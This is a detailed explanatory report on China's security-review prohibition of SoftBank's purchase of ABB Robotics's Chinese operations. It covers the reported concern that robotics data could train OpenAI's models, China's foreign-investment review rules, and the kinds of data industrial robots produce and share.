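# China's Block on SoftBank's Purchase of ABB Robotics

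## The sale, the prohibition and what has been confirmed

ABB Robotics is the industrial robot division of ABB, an engineering group based in Zürich. In October 2025 ABB agreed to sell it to SoftBank Group, a Japanese technology investor, for $5.375 billion. The sale needed the consent of regulators in several places. On 4 November 2026 SoftBank received notice that it could not acquire ABB's robotics business in China. The notice came from China's Office of the Working Mechanism for Foreign Investment Security Review (the Security Review Office), which examines whether foreign investments threaten national security. The office is part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency.

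The reported reason for the refusal is that Chinese officials feared robotics data would go abroad and be used to train AI models, including those of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. SoftBank holds a large stake in OpenAI. The Financial Times reported the officials' concern on 5 November, citing unnamed people. Robotics data are the records that robots produce or use at work, such as movements, forces, camera images and faults.

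Both companies have confirmed that China imposed a prohibition, but no named source has given a reason for it.

### ABB Robotics and its buyer

ABB Robotics sells robot arms and other industrial equipment to manufacturers, including BMW, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank to Buy ABB’s Robotics Arm in $5.4 Billion Deal* (2025). It has about 7,000 employees. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on SoftBank's loan for the purchase, ranks it second in the world among industrial robot makers and says more than 430,000 of its machines are installed in 44 countries.

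ABB's robotics division is a solid business but is not growing much. Unaudited figures that ABB supplied for the sale put the division's revenue at $2.258 billion in 2022, $2.452 billion in 2023 and $2.279 billion in 2024. Its operating profit rose from $186 million in 2022 to $349 million in 2023, then fell to $277 million in 2024, a margin of about 12%. ABB's measure of operating profit excludes restructuring costs and some one-off items. The division brought in nearly 7% of ABB's total revenue, according to the business news site Verdict.

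China matters more to the division than those totals suggest. It is the largest market for ABB's robots, according to Inside IT's *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026), a report by the Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA. ABB makes more than 90% of the robots it sells to Chinese customers inside the country, and since 2022 it has run a $150 million robot factory in Shanghai.

It is less clear how many people the robotics business employs in China. EconoTimes' *China Bars SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) repeats a Financial Times figure of about 12,700. That cannot be right if the whole division employs 7,000 people worldwide, and it probably counts everyone who works for ABB in China. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国否决软银54亿美元收购ABB机器人业务* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives a more believable figure of more than 2,000, which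 would mean that nearly 30% of the division's staff work in China.

SoftBank mostly owns stakes in other companies, partly through a series of investment funds called the Vision Fund, so its profits rise and fall with the value of those stakes. *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes SoftBank, which Masayoshi Son founded, as an early investor in internet technology that has focused on AI, telecommunications, robotics and e-commerce.

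The relevant SoftBank holding here is OpenAI, in which it agreed to invest another $30 billion in February 2026. According to SoftBank Group's *Press Releases*, that would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%. The total is twelve times the price of ABB Robotics. The two companies also have a joint venture in Japan, SB OAI Japan, and SoftBank is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres. But SoftBank would have only a minority stake in OpenAI, whereas it was going to own ABB Robotics outright. Anything passing from ABB's robots to OpenAI's models would therefore have to move between two companies with different owners.

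### The agreement of 8 October 2025

ABB had first planned to spin the division off as a separate company with its own stock-market listing. It dropped that plan on the day it signed with SoftBank. Inside IT reports that ABB found SoftBank's offer more attractive than a spin-off.

Under the deal described in SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025), ABB would first move its robotics business into a new holding company in Zürich, led by Marc Segura, the division's president. A SoftBank subsidiary would then buy all the holding company's shares. The $5.375 billion price is what ABB calls enterprise value, the price before adjustments for the business's cash, debt and working capital on the closing date. It is about 2.4 times the division's 2024 revenue, or 17 times its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation.

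SoftBank was buying a single company that held the whole division, including the Chinese operations, rather than buying factories and sales offices under separate contracts. This feature of the design became important a year later.

The agreement was subject to regulatory approvals "including in the European Union, China, and the United States", and to other customary conditions. SoftBank expected to close the purchase in mid-to-late 2026.

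SoftBank wanted ABB's robotics business to further its declared mission of bringing about artificial super intelligence, for which it says it is investing in AI chips, AI robots, AI data centres and energy. It already owned stakes in several robotics companies, including Berkshire Grey, AutoStore, Agile Robots and Skild AI. ABB would add a trusted brand, sales channels, long relationships with customers and machines already at work in factories. "SoftBank's next frontier is Physical AI," Son said in the announcement, using the industry's name for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. ABB's chief executive, Morten Wierod, also spoke of a new era of AI-based robotics.

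In the announcement, SoftBank promised to fuse robots with super intelligence, but it did not mention OpenAI by name or say anything about collecting data from ABB's robots. SoftBank was, however, OpenAI's partner in Japan and in Stargate, so the reported worry is not a far-fetched reading of what SoftBank said it wanted. That does not establish whether the worry is technically sound.

### From signing to prohibition

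For most of the following year the sale seems to have moved along normally. The European Commission approved it in March 2026 without conditions, according to Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). Inside IT confirms the approval but gives neither date nor terms. On 9 November, Sputnik reported that the American review was unfinished. This is consistent with ABB's statement, after the Chinese decision, that the transaction still needed regulatory clearances.

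On 6 August, Linklaters announced that SoftBank had arranged a loan equivalent to $1.75 billion for the purchase, roughly a third of the price. Banks evidently still treated the sale as likely in late summer.

SoftBank, too, apparently expected approval in late October. According to Inside IT, the Financial Times' sources said the decision came as a surprise and that SoftBank had still been counting on approval the week before.

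SoftBank said it received the notice on Wednesday 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026), published three days later. The first reports, on 5 November, relayed ABB's statement without saying when SoftBank had been notified.

The Financial Times broke the news on Thursday 5 November. ABB confirmed the prohibition the same day and said it had learned of it from SoftBank. SoftBank's spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg that day, but by 6 November SoftBank had also confirmed a veto on the Chinese operations, according to Radar Digital's *China blocks SoftBank's acquisition of ABB Robotics* (2026).

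Both companies said they were still talking, and ABB described the work on the transaction as constructive. When the Swiss financial news agency AWP asked what the decision meant for the sale as a whole, ABB declined to elaborate. As of 7 November, neither company had announced a new timetable, although the closing window SoftBank had set expires at the end of December.

ABB has a financial interest in completing the sale, from which it had expected net proceeds of about $5.3 billion. It had recently announced that it would buy Rotork, a British automation company, for $5.5 billion, and Wierod had cited the expected income from the robotics sale when he presented that purchase. This doesn't make ABB's account of the prohibition false, but it gives the company reason to describe the bad news as narrowly as it accurately can and to stress that talks are continuing.

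### What China prohibited

ABB and SoftBank both said that the Security Review Office had prohibited the acquisition in China. Their statements are narrower than many headlines, which said that China had blocked the whole $5.4 billion deal.

The same article often describes the prohibition both as a block on the whole deal and as one limited to China. In *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics*, published in the trade publication The Robot Report, Wessling (2026) refers to the full deal in the title but writes in the text that the office prohibited the acquisition "in the country". Similarly, the Spanish agency Europa Press gives the price of the whole division, in euros, in the headline of *China bloquea la compra por 4.782 millones de la división de robótica* (2026), but reports in the first sentence that the authorities prohibited the purchase of the business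 in China and thereby hindered the rest.

*中国叫停软银54亿美元收购ABB机器人业务 软银AI扩张计划受挫* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's coverage by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that ABB wrote in an email that the office had blocked the $5.4 billion transaction. This is probably a loose paraphrase, because EconoTimes and Inside IT both report that ABB referred only to the business in China, and SoftBank's later confirmation is consistent with their reports.

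The Financial Times report is harder to discount because its sources specifically said that the authorities would block the full sale. ABB said that the ban concerned China, but both accounts could accurately describe the same decision. SoftBank had contracted to buy a single holding company with everything in it, so a ban on buying the Chinese part stops the purchase as drafted unless ABB removes that part first.

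A stronger reading is that Chinese officials object to SoftBank owning any of ABB Robotics, wherever it operates. In that case, a sale that excluded the Chinese business would meet the same resistance, whatever the formal reach of the Security Review Office. If officials object only to SoftBank owning the business in China, selling the rest might be a way out, and the newspaper's sources said officials had themselves considered having parts of the business go to Chinese owners. The companies' statements support this narrower reading. So does the officials' reported interest in a split, which would be pointless if they wanted to stop SoftBank altogether.

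The text of the notice would settle much of this, but the coverage does not quote it. The public knows only what SoftBank, which received the notice, and ABB have chosen to say about its scope. ABB heard of the decision from SoftBank, so its account is second-hand.

### Where the reported reason comes from

Everything published about the motive comes from one Financial Times article. Wessling, EconoTimes and Inside IT all credit the newspaper, and none adds its own source, so five outlets repeating the data concern are no better evidence than one.

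ABB gave no reason, and EconoTimes' account of SoftBank's statement mentions none. The reports of 5 to 9 November do not quote the NDRC or any Chinese ministry on the case. In April 2026 the same office blocked a foreign purchase of the AI company Manus, which had announced that it was joining Meta. The NDRC published a notice of that decision, but the notice named neither the buyer nor a reason. The office would therefore not have explained the ABB decision whatever its motive was, so the lack of an explanation is little evidence of whether the newspaper was right.

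The newspaper's sources were right about the decision before either company had confirmed it, so at least some of them were well placed, but they may not have known the motive. "People familiar with the matter" may be Chinese officials, but they may equally be bankers, lawyers or managers on the companies' side. The detail about SoftBank's surprise suggests that at least one source was inside or close to SoftBank. Such a person would know which questions the reviewers had asked and which remedies they had raised, and would infer the motive from those. Such a person's account is decent evidence of what the officials discussed, but weaker evidence of what decided the case.

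Inside IT introduces the data worry with the words *unter anderem*, "among other things", and also reports that the authorities had looked into whether intellectual property had to remain in China. Intellectual property covers designs, software and know-how that ABB already owns, which a government might want to keep in the country even if the robots recorded no data. Shorter retellings tend to omit this second concern, which makes data look like the whole explanation.

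The reports do not make clear which data are at issue. EconoTimes writes of "robotics data" that could leave China, while Inside IT writes of data from *Robotikproduktion* (robotics production). Read literally, the German phrase refers to data from the plants where ABB builds robots. The English phrase could just as well mean data from the factories where ABB's customers use the robots to weld and assemble. Those data would be far larger in volume and more varied, and they would belong to different companies. The German wording is probably only a translator's choice, but no available quotation from an official settles the question.

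The reported reason is therefore best treated as a serious claim from people close to the case. It may be incomplete, and nobody has tested it publicly.

### The share prices

SoftBank's shares closed 6.8% lower in Tokyo on 5 November. Most of the fall came before the Financial Times published the news from China, although several reports implied that the news caused it. The shares were already down by about 5% before the article appeared, so investors' reactions to it could explain less than two percentage points of the fall. Some investors may have heard earlier, since SoftBank had received its notice the day before, but there is no evidence of that.

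A move of this size means little for SoftBank, as the following days show. On 10 November the shares closed nearly 14% higher, Kageyama reports, just before the company announced a loss of 1.1 trillion yen, about $7 billion, for the three months to September. The next morning they fell by as much as 11% before partly recovering, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026), a Dow Jones report. The report attributes part of the quarterly loss to $3.7 billion in charges on power equipment for American data centres. With swings this large, the market's reaction to one $5.4 billion purchase cannot be isolated.

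ABB's shares were down 1.1% on the morning of 5 November. A small move is about what one would expect, because ABB earns about 93% of its revenue outside robotics and still owned the robotics business.

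## China's security review and why it reaches a Swiss-Japanese sale

SoftBank, a Japanese company, agreed to buy the shares of a Zürich holding company from ABB, which is Swiss. China could intervene because the purchase would also give SoftBank ABB's robot factory in Shanghai and the rest of the division's Chinese operations. Chinese law counts such a purchase as a foreign investment in China, even if the buyer and seller sign the contract elsewhere. The government can forbid the Chinese part of the purchase on national security grounds. It has no such power over ABB's robot business in other countries, but a ban on the Chinese part makes the rest harder to sell.

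### The law behind the review

Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, establishes a state security review of foreign investment that affects or may affect national security, and makes the review decision final. The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce issued the working rules, the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment (the Measures), in December 2020, and they took effect on 18 January 2021. Baker McKenzie's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) contains all 23 articles in English. The NDRC and the ministry jointly lead the Security Review Office.

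China began reviewing foreign takeovers of domestic companies for security in 2011, according to an official statement cited in Pekingnologist's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules*. Under pressure from its trading partners, China later adopted a "negative list", which names the sectors where the government restricts foreign investors and leaves the others open. According to the American law firm WilmerHale (2020), this left a gap in the review of foreign investment, which the Measures were an attempt to fill. A foreign purchase in an open sector can therefore still fail the security review.

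Neither text seems to have changed since. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), a law firm's guide, still lists them as the governing rules and describes enforcement as more assertive. The related rules on foreign acquisitions of domestic companies may change. In July 2026 Meng Huating, who heads the Ministry of Commerce's foreign investment department, promised to speed up their revision, according to 每经网's *商务部：将加快修订出台关于外国投资者并购境内企业的规定* (2026). An official action plan, summarised five days later in MLex's *China unveils action plan to stabilize, optimize foreign investment* (2026), called for the same revision.

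Several other new rules cover Chinese investment abroad. A State Council regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2026). Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* explains that the regulation created a security review for Chinese investments in other countries and for later transfers of those assets. The NDRC then issued revised measures, effective 1 December, according to *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (闫, 2026). These rules do not apply to SoftBank, a foreign company investing in China, but they are easy to confuse with the review that stopped it because the NDRC has a leading role in both.

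### What counts as national security

The Measures do not define national security. When the NDRC announced them, it "did not specify what activities" would affect national security, The News International reported.

The National Security Law of 2015, one of the laws on which the Measures are based, defines the term in Article 2. National security means that the state faces relatively little danger or threat, from home or abroad, to its political power, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustainable economic and social development, and its other major interests. It also includes the ability to keep these interests safe.

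China's definition of national security covers much more than defence. It includes economic development, so an official might object that Chinese robot makers would fall behind if a foreign rival trained its models on data from Chinese factories. The official could call this a national security matter without pointing to any military use. The definition also includes other major interests, which could cover almost anything else.

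The Measures on foreign investment do not list what officials may consider. Such a list appears in the rules on supply-chain investigations that the Ministry of Commerce issued in June 2026, and it includes effects on technology, data and the flow of goods (商务部 2026).

The rules require the office to open a special review, the most thorough stage, if an investment "will or could" affect national security. But the office may prohibit the investment only if it finds that the investment will affect national security. On paper, a possibility that robotics data would reach OpenAI's models is enough for a long review but not for a prohibition. Outsiders cannot check whether the office applied the stricter test in SoftBank's case, because it has published no reasons.

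### From filing to decision

A foreign investor must file with the office before investing in China's arms industry or its suppliers, or near a military site, however small the stake. Outside defence, the investor must file if it would gain "actual control" of a business in an important sector that bears on national security. The sectors include agriculture, energy, major equipment, infrastructure, information technology, finance and key technologies, and the list ends with "other important sectors". The rules set no minimum price or turnover and, as Pekingnologist points out, do not define a key technology.

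Industrial robots would fit most easily under major equipment or key technologies. The public does not know which heading the office used.

An investor has actual control of a company if it holds at least half of the equity. An investor with a smaller stake has it too if its votes give it major influence over the decisions of the board or the shareholders. The definition also covers any other arrangement that gives the investor major influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. SoftBank was going to own all of ABB Robotics, so it clearly met the first test.

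An investor who is unsure whether to file can ask the office first, although Dechert warns that the office does not give even an informal opinion. The office can also demand a filing for investments within the listed categories, as Baker McKenzie's translation correctly has it. Pekingnologist's English version has "outside" instead of "within", which would make the office's reach almost unlimited, but the Chinese text printed beside it has the opposite word.

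Companies, associations and ordinary citizens can propose a review too. Pekingnologist calls this provision a "wild card" because a competitor could use it to obstruct a purchase.

The filing contains a declaration, the investment plan and the investor's explanation of whether the investment will affect national security. The office then has 15 working days to decide whether a review is necessary. If so, it carries out a general review within 30 working days, after which it can clear the investment but cannot yet prohibit it. If it still sees a possible danger, it must open a special review and has another 60 working days to complete it. The investor may not go ahead with the investment during this process.

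The limits add up to 105 working days, or about five months, but a review can last much longer. The office can extend the special review in special circumstances, and the Measures don't cap the extension. Time the investor spends gathering extra documents doesn't count toward the limits, and the count starts over if the investor changes its plan.

Nearly thirteen months passed between ABB's agreement with SoftBank and the prohibition. The office does not publicise filings, according to Dechert, and the date of SoftBank's filing is unknown, so the gap is not in itself a sign of trouble.

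SoftBank was reportedly surprised by the decision. However, the office can prohibit an investment only after a special review, and it must tell the investor in writing when it opens one. If the office followed its own rules, SoftBank knew before the decision that officials saw at least a possible threat to national security. A special review that used its full 60 working days without a pause would have begun in early August, at about the time SoftBank arranged its bank loan. So when SoftBank was counting on approval in late October, it probably believed that it could satisfy the officials' concerns.

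### The possible outcomes

After a special review, the office can clear the investment, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. It can attach conditions only if they would remove the effect on national security and the investor accepts them in writing. Officials then check compliance by asking for documents or inspecting the site. An investor that breaks the conditions and refuses to correct the breach has to sell the investment.

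The Measures allow the office to accept conditions but do not require it to, even when they would work. The prohibition could therefore mean that officials thought no condition was good enough, that SoftBank refused one, or that the office chose not to offer any. The Financial Times' sources said officials had considered having parts of the business go to Chinese owners, which suggests at least some discussion of a remedy.

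Once the office prohibits an investment, the investor must not make it. An investor who has already completed the purchase must sell the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. SoftBank had not completed its purchase, so it is only required not to go ahead.

SoftBank has no obvious way to appeal. Article 35 makes the decision final, and the Measures name no body that could hear a complaint. The Chinese text of the article is slightly narrower than Pekingnologist's English version, because it applies to security review decisions *made in accordance with law*. A lawyer could argue that a decision reached in breach of the procedure does not qualify, but would still have to find a court willing to hear the argument.

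A new plan is more promising than a challenge to the order. During a review, the investor can change or withdraw its proposal. The Measures do not cover a different proposal made after a prohibition, but they do not forbid one. ABB and SoftBank could therefore keep talking after 4 November without defying the order.

### Why a sale in Zürich counts as an investment in China

The legal basis for China's involvement is the word "indirectly" in Article 2 of the Measures. The article defines foreign investment as investment activity that foreign investors conduct "directly or indirectly" in China, including buying shares in companies there or buying their assets.

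SoftBank would have made a direct investment if it had bought only ABB's Shanghai robotics operations. Instead, it agreed to buy the Zürich holding company that was to become their parent. Through the holding company, SoftBank would have had the same control over the companies that run the Shanghai factory as a direct purchase would have given it. It could have chosen their managers, set their budgets and decided what to do with their technology. If China reviewed only direct purchases, any buyer could avoid the review by acquiring a parent company abroad.

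Article 2 applies when a foreign investor acquires a company in China, whoever the seller is. The sale therefore counted as a new foreign investment even though the Shanghai factory already had a foreign owner. China had been content for ABB to own the factory, but the office was now judging SoftBank as the buyer.

This rule also explains why ABB, by its own account, learned of the prohibition from SoftBank. The office has to notify the foreign investor or the party inside China, and ABB's head office in Zürich is neither.

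Other countries also claim authority over sales between foreign companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which carries out the American security review, can examine one foreign company's takeover of another if the target has a business in the United States.

### What the order forbids and what it makes harder

Legally, the order applies only to China. The office can forbid SoftBank to acquire ABB's Chinese robotics companies and their assets, whether directly or through other companies, but it cannot stop ABB from selling SoftBank a factory in Europe or America. If ABB first removed the Chinese companies from the sale, SoftBank would apparently be making no investment in China, and the office would have nothing to review.

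The catch-all in the definition of control covers major influence over a company's technology. If ABB separated the Chinese business but left it dependent on designs and software from a parent that SoftBank owned, the office could argue that SoftBank still had actual control without holding any shares in it. To avoid the prohibition, a sale would therefore need to deal with licences and software as well as ownership.

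The main sanction under the Measures is a forced sale, and there are no fines. Investors who fail to file, supply false documents or break the conditions of an approval also get a bad entry in the state's credit records and face penalties from other agencies. If ABB and SoftBank closed the sale in Zürich without China's approval, Chinese officials could do little about the holding company, but they could act against its Chinese factory and subsidiaries. The companies are unlikely to do this, since their agreement makes regulatory approval in China a condition of closing.

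Beijing's practical leverage extends beyond the order. China is the robotics division's largest market, so without it SoftBank would be buying a different business, presumably at a different price. ABB also has reason to stay on good terms with the Chinese government, even if the law lets it sell the rest of the robotics division, because its other divisions operate in China too.

Chinese officials could also use other powers against a foreign company. Under its unreliable entity list rules, the government can restrict or prohibit investment in China by foreigners it accuses of endangering the country's security or development interests, according to Dechert. The supply-chain rules that the Ministry of Commerce issued in June 2026 apply to foreign companies that damage or threaten China's supply chains by breaking off normal business with Chinese customers or discriminating against them.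 After an investigation, the ministry can bar such a company from trading with China or investing there, and can forbid Chinese companies to deal with it.

These rules might become relevant if a split left Chinese factories without spare parts or software for their ABB robots, but that is speculation, and the reports of the prohibition mention no threat to use the rules. The commercial terms are a safer explanation for the pressure on the wider sale, because SoftBank was to buy the whole division in one piece.

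### Merger review, export controls and data exports

SoftBank's October 2025 announcement listed China among the places where it needed regulatory approval, but did not specify which Chinese approvals. China can require merger review of a large takeover as well as security review. In merger review, the State Administration for Market Regulation examines whether the deal would harm competition. Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, it must publish its prohibitions and conditional approvals, and a company that disagrees can ask for reconsideration and then go to court. A deal can pass this review and still fail the security review, which examines the effect on national security. For the same reason, the European Commission's approval of the sale was a poor guide to what the Security Review Office would do.

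China's technology export controls apply to technology leaving the country, regardless of who owns it. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Selling the shares of a company in Zürich does not in itself export technology from Shanghai, but a new owner could need a licence to later send designs or control software developed there to laboratories abroad.

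The two ministries proposed a revision of the catalogue on 16 October 2026, less than three weeks before the prohibition, and took comments until 15 November. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to EconoTimes. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that these include AI models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad, but not access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

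The Security Review Office did not need the draft to prohibit the purchase, because the Foreign Investment Law gives it that power. The draft and the ABB decision may be connected, since the Ministry of Commerce helps to lead the office and officials had reportedly asked whether ABB's intellectual property had to stay in China. But the ministry called the revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any country or company. At most, the timing shows that the ministry was already concerned with keeping AI technology in the country when the office made its decision.

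China has also broadened its general power to stop exports. A revision of the Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, lets authorities ban or restrict trade linked to activities that endanger China's security or development interests, as Caixin Global (2025) reported.

Under separate rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, assesses certain transfers of data abroad. These include transfers of "important data", a category in Chinese law for data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest.

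| Regime | Authority | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | Security Review Office, led by the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce | Does the investment affect national security? | Prohibit the investment, attach conditions or order the investor to sell |
| Merger review | State Administration for Market Regulation | Would the takeover eliminate or restrict competition? | Prohibit the takeover or attach conditions |
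| Technology export control | Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology | Is the technology in the catalogue of prohibited or restricted exports? | Ban the export or refuse a licence |
| Approval of data exports | Cyberspace Administration of China | Would the transfer endanger national security, the public interest or people's rights? | Refuse approval for the transfer |

The security review determines who can own a business, whereas export rules only restrict individual transfers out of the country. If officials worried only about particular files or designs leaving China, they had narrower tools than prohibiting the sale. They may have doubted that those tools would stop an owner with a strong reason to move the data, or they may have had other objections to SoftBank.

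### Unexplained and final decisions

When China published the Measures, Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Issues National Security Rules on Foreign Investment* described them as "potentially broad". Because the test is broad and there are no public reasons and no appeal, an investor has little protection against a decision that is mistaken or serves some other purpose. The office must notify the investor in writing and spell out any conditions, but the Measures do not require it to justify a prohibition. Dechert expects the office to release decisions only to the parties. The office has published no systematic figures on its work, and its first published decision on an individual case, which concerned the AI company Manus, came in April 2026, more than five years after the Measures took effect. Future investors therefore have very few precedents to show them what the office will accept.

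This fits poorly with the purpose of the rules, which, according to Chen in China Justice Observer, is to make the review more standardised, accurate and transparent. In an official Q&A quoted by Pekingnologist, the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce promised precise reviews and denied that the system was protectionist. They also pointed to similar laws in the United States, the European Union, Australia, Germany, Japan and Britain.

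China's secrecy is fairly ordinary, but investors have less chance to contest the case against them in China than in the United States. CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment, keeps its filings confidential and rarely explains a decision in public, and American courts cannot review a president's decision to block a takeover. The United States does publish yearly statistics on its reviews, however, and an American appeals court ruled in 2014, in a case brought by the Chinese-owned company Ralls, that an investor must be able to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

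In the same questions and answers, the Chinese authorities promised to give investors the office's "opinions and decision". If the office kept that promise, SoftBank may know more than the public about why China blocked the purchase.

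## What data factory robots produce and who can see it

The officials' reported worry about robotics data is short enough for a headline, and Tiarsmith (2026), in *Beijing Reportedly Feared Chinese Robot Data Could End Up Training OpenAI's Models*, puts it in one. It is that short because it skips several steps. Spelled out as an argument for prohibiting the purchase, it would run roughly as follows:

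1. ABB's robots in China produce data that the robotics business can reach.
2. Such data would help to train AI models.
3. If SoftBank owned the business, the data would be likelier to leave China and reach developers such as OpenAI.
4. This would harm China's security.
5. Nothing short of a prohibition would prevent it.

This is a reconstruction, and the officials who decided the case may have reasoned differently. But the data concern justifies a ban only if all five premises hold. If only the last one is false, the officials had a real concern but could have addressed it by attaching conditions to the purchase.

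The first premise can be checked against ABB's published manuals, service descriptions and contract terms, and it is true to a limited extent. ABB can access data from robots connected to its servers, but these are probably a minority, and most of the data it describes collecting is about the machines' condition.

### What a robot records

A typical industrial robot has an arm with six motorised joints, called axes, and a controller, the computer that runs the program and drives the motors. The controller must track every joint to move the arm, so the robot produces data even if nobody keeps them. Cameras, force sensors and engineering software produce more.

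| Kind of data | What it contains | What it reveals about a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions and forces | The angle and speed of each joint, the torque (turning force) of each motor and sometimes the contact force at the tool | How fast the line runs and how the robot does the job, such as how hard it presses a part into place |
| Camera and depth images | Pictures of the work area, or the distance from the camera to each point in it | The product, the parts and tools around it, and sometimes the workers |
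| Robot programs | The instructions, positions and settings for a task | The manufacturing method, in a form that another robot could repeat |
| Simulation models | A three-dimensional model of a production line with its robots and machines | The layout and planned capacity of the line, possibly before the factory builds it |
| Fault and maintenance records | Alarms, temperatures, hours of use, wear and repairs | How heavily the factory uses its machines and where production breaks down |

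A competitor would probably learn most from the robots' programs. A welding program for a car body contains the position and order of every weld and the speed of the tool, and engineers may have spent weeks tuning these settings. Fault records seem less sensitive. Hours of use, if collected from enough factories, would show how busy a whole industry is.

Joint data are hard to interpret on their own because they show how a tool moved but not what it touched. An image from the same moment supplies that context, so an outsider (or an AI model) can learn more from the two together than from either alone.

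### How much data one arm makes

ABB sells an option called Externally Guided Motion, which lets a robot exchange data with an outside computer while it works. The robot typically sends feedback 250 times a second, according to abb_motion_program_exec's *EGM Support*, the documentation of a software package for controlling ABB robots. Suppose that a six-axis arm logs the position, speed and torque of each joint at that rate and stores every reading as a 4-byte number:

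6 axes × 3 quantities × 4 bytes × 250 readings a second = 18,000 bytes a second

That is 18 kilobytes a second, or about 1.56 gigabytes over 24 hours. An ordinary mobile connection could carry it. A year of non-stop logging would come to less than 600 gigabytes, which fits on one hard disk.

A single high-definition camera that takes 30 images a second, each 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 3 bytes per pixel, produces about 187 megabytes a second before compression, more than 10,000 times as much data as the arm. Compressed to 4 megabits a second, the video would still come to about 43 gigabytes a day, or 28 times as much as the arm produces.

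The example illustrates the scale and does not describe what ABB collects. The signals inside a controller can add up to much more data. *DataAct3.2 for Connected Product MELFAseries*, a notice from the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi Electric to its European customers, puts the output of the company's robots at up to 22.5 megabytes a second, including temperatures, voltages and the detailed signals that control the motors. One robot running at that rate would fill a two-terabyte disk in about a day, so nobody is likely to keep all of it.

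A log of joint movements, however, is small enough to send anywhere. Whether ABB receives such a log depends on how ABB and its customers have set up the robots.

### What reaches ABB

A robot's data can stay in the factory. Omron, another Japanese manufacturer, tells customers that some of its robots store all user data on a memory card in the controller. ABB's robots can also run without an outside connection.

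Some of ABB's OmniCore controllers come with a free mobile data link, according to the manual for the OmniCore C30 (ABB, 2024). When switched on, these controllers connect to ABB's Connected Services platform by themselves and begin sending data, though the customer can turn the link off at any time. That passage in the manual makes no exception for China, but this does not prove that ABB ships robots there with the mobile link. The E10 controller has only an Ethernet port, so the customer has to connect it to a network.

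ABB's website gives a different impression. It lists five steps for connecting a robot, including putting it online and copying a code from its handheld control panel into a web application called MyRobot. A customer who follows these steps has chosen to take part. But the controller may send some data from the start, and registration may only let the customer see them. If so, a factory manager who never registered might not know the robot was sending anything.

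Connected Services consists of five services:

- Condition monitoring follows measurements from the controller and the arm around the clock, and takes a snapshot of the system when an alarm goes off.
- Backup management copies the robot's full program to the cloud or to another server.
- Remote access lets ABB's experts into the controller and the equipment connected to it, at the customer's request and under the customer's supervision.
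- Fleet assessment compares a customer's robots with other robots connected to ABB, to find the ones under most strain.
- Asset optimisation provides regular reports on how the robots perform.

"Even when the robot is working fine, we are doing diagnostics," ABB's David Quevedo said in Control Global's *Choose the robot service offerings you need*. ABB says the experts who study the data in its cloud work from logs and alarms. According to ABB's *Data driven services*, the company also offers a one-time analysis of each robot's motion cycle, which would require at least a short recording of how the arm moves.

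None of these descriptions mentions camera images or a continuous record of every joint. But backups hold the robot programs, which are far more sensitive than a list of alarms. Remote access could also expose any cameras a customer had connected to the controller.

Engineers use ABB's RobotStudio software to build simulation models of new lines and program them offline, without disturbing production. A customer can do this without giving ABB the models or programs. However, ABB also offers engineering and system integration in China. When its staff design a line for a customer, they have the model and the programs from the beginning, with or without an internet connection.

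ABB can collect data in its own robot factory in Shanghai without anyone's permission. ABB's *New 67,000 m2 robotics facility represents $150 million investment* describes networked production cells there and the use of data to raise productivity. Officials may have been worried about data from robot production, as Inside IT's German wording suggested, and the factory does produce such data.

### Where the data sit and who owns them

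ABB's general terms for its digital services (ABB, 2020) contain special rules for China. The customer's contract is with ABB (China) Limited and its affiliates, which provide the services from data centres inside the country. ABB can revise the terms by notifying its customers, so today's contracts may differ.

Some of those data centres may belong to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. In September 2019, ABB and Huawei announced that ABB would offer its digital services to Chinese customers through Huawei's cloud, according to Huawei Cloud's *ABB partners with Huawei for industrial cloud in China* (2019). But ABB calls Huawei's cloud an "additional" option, so it may not hold data from every connected robot in China.

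Data stored in China can still be sent abroad. Under the 2020 terms, ABB may export a customer's content "based on your consent" and may require the customer to sign any legally necessary transfer agreement or consent form. Chinese law can also require official approval for the transfer.

ABB advertises its fleet comparison as covering its "entire population of connected robots". Unless ABB compares Chinese robots only with one another, some information about robots must cross the Chinese border. At a trade fair in China, ABB demonstrated live monitoring of robots in customers' factories around the world, so information has certainly travelled into the country.

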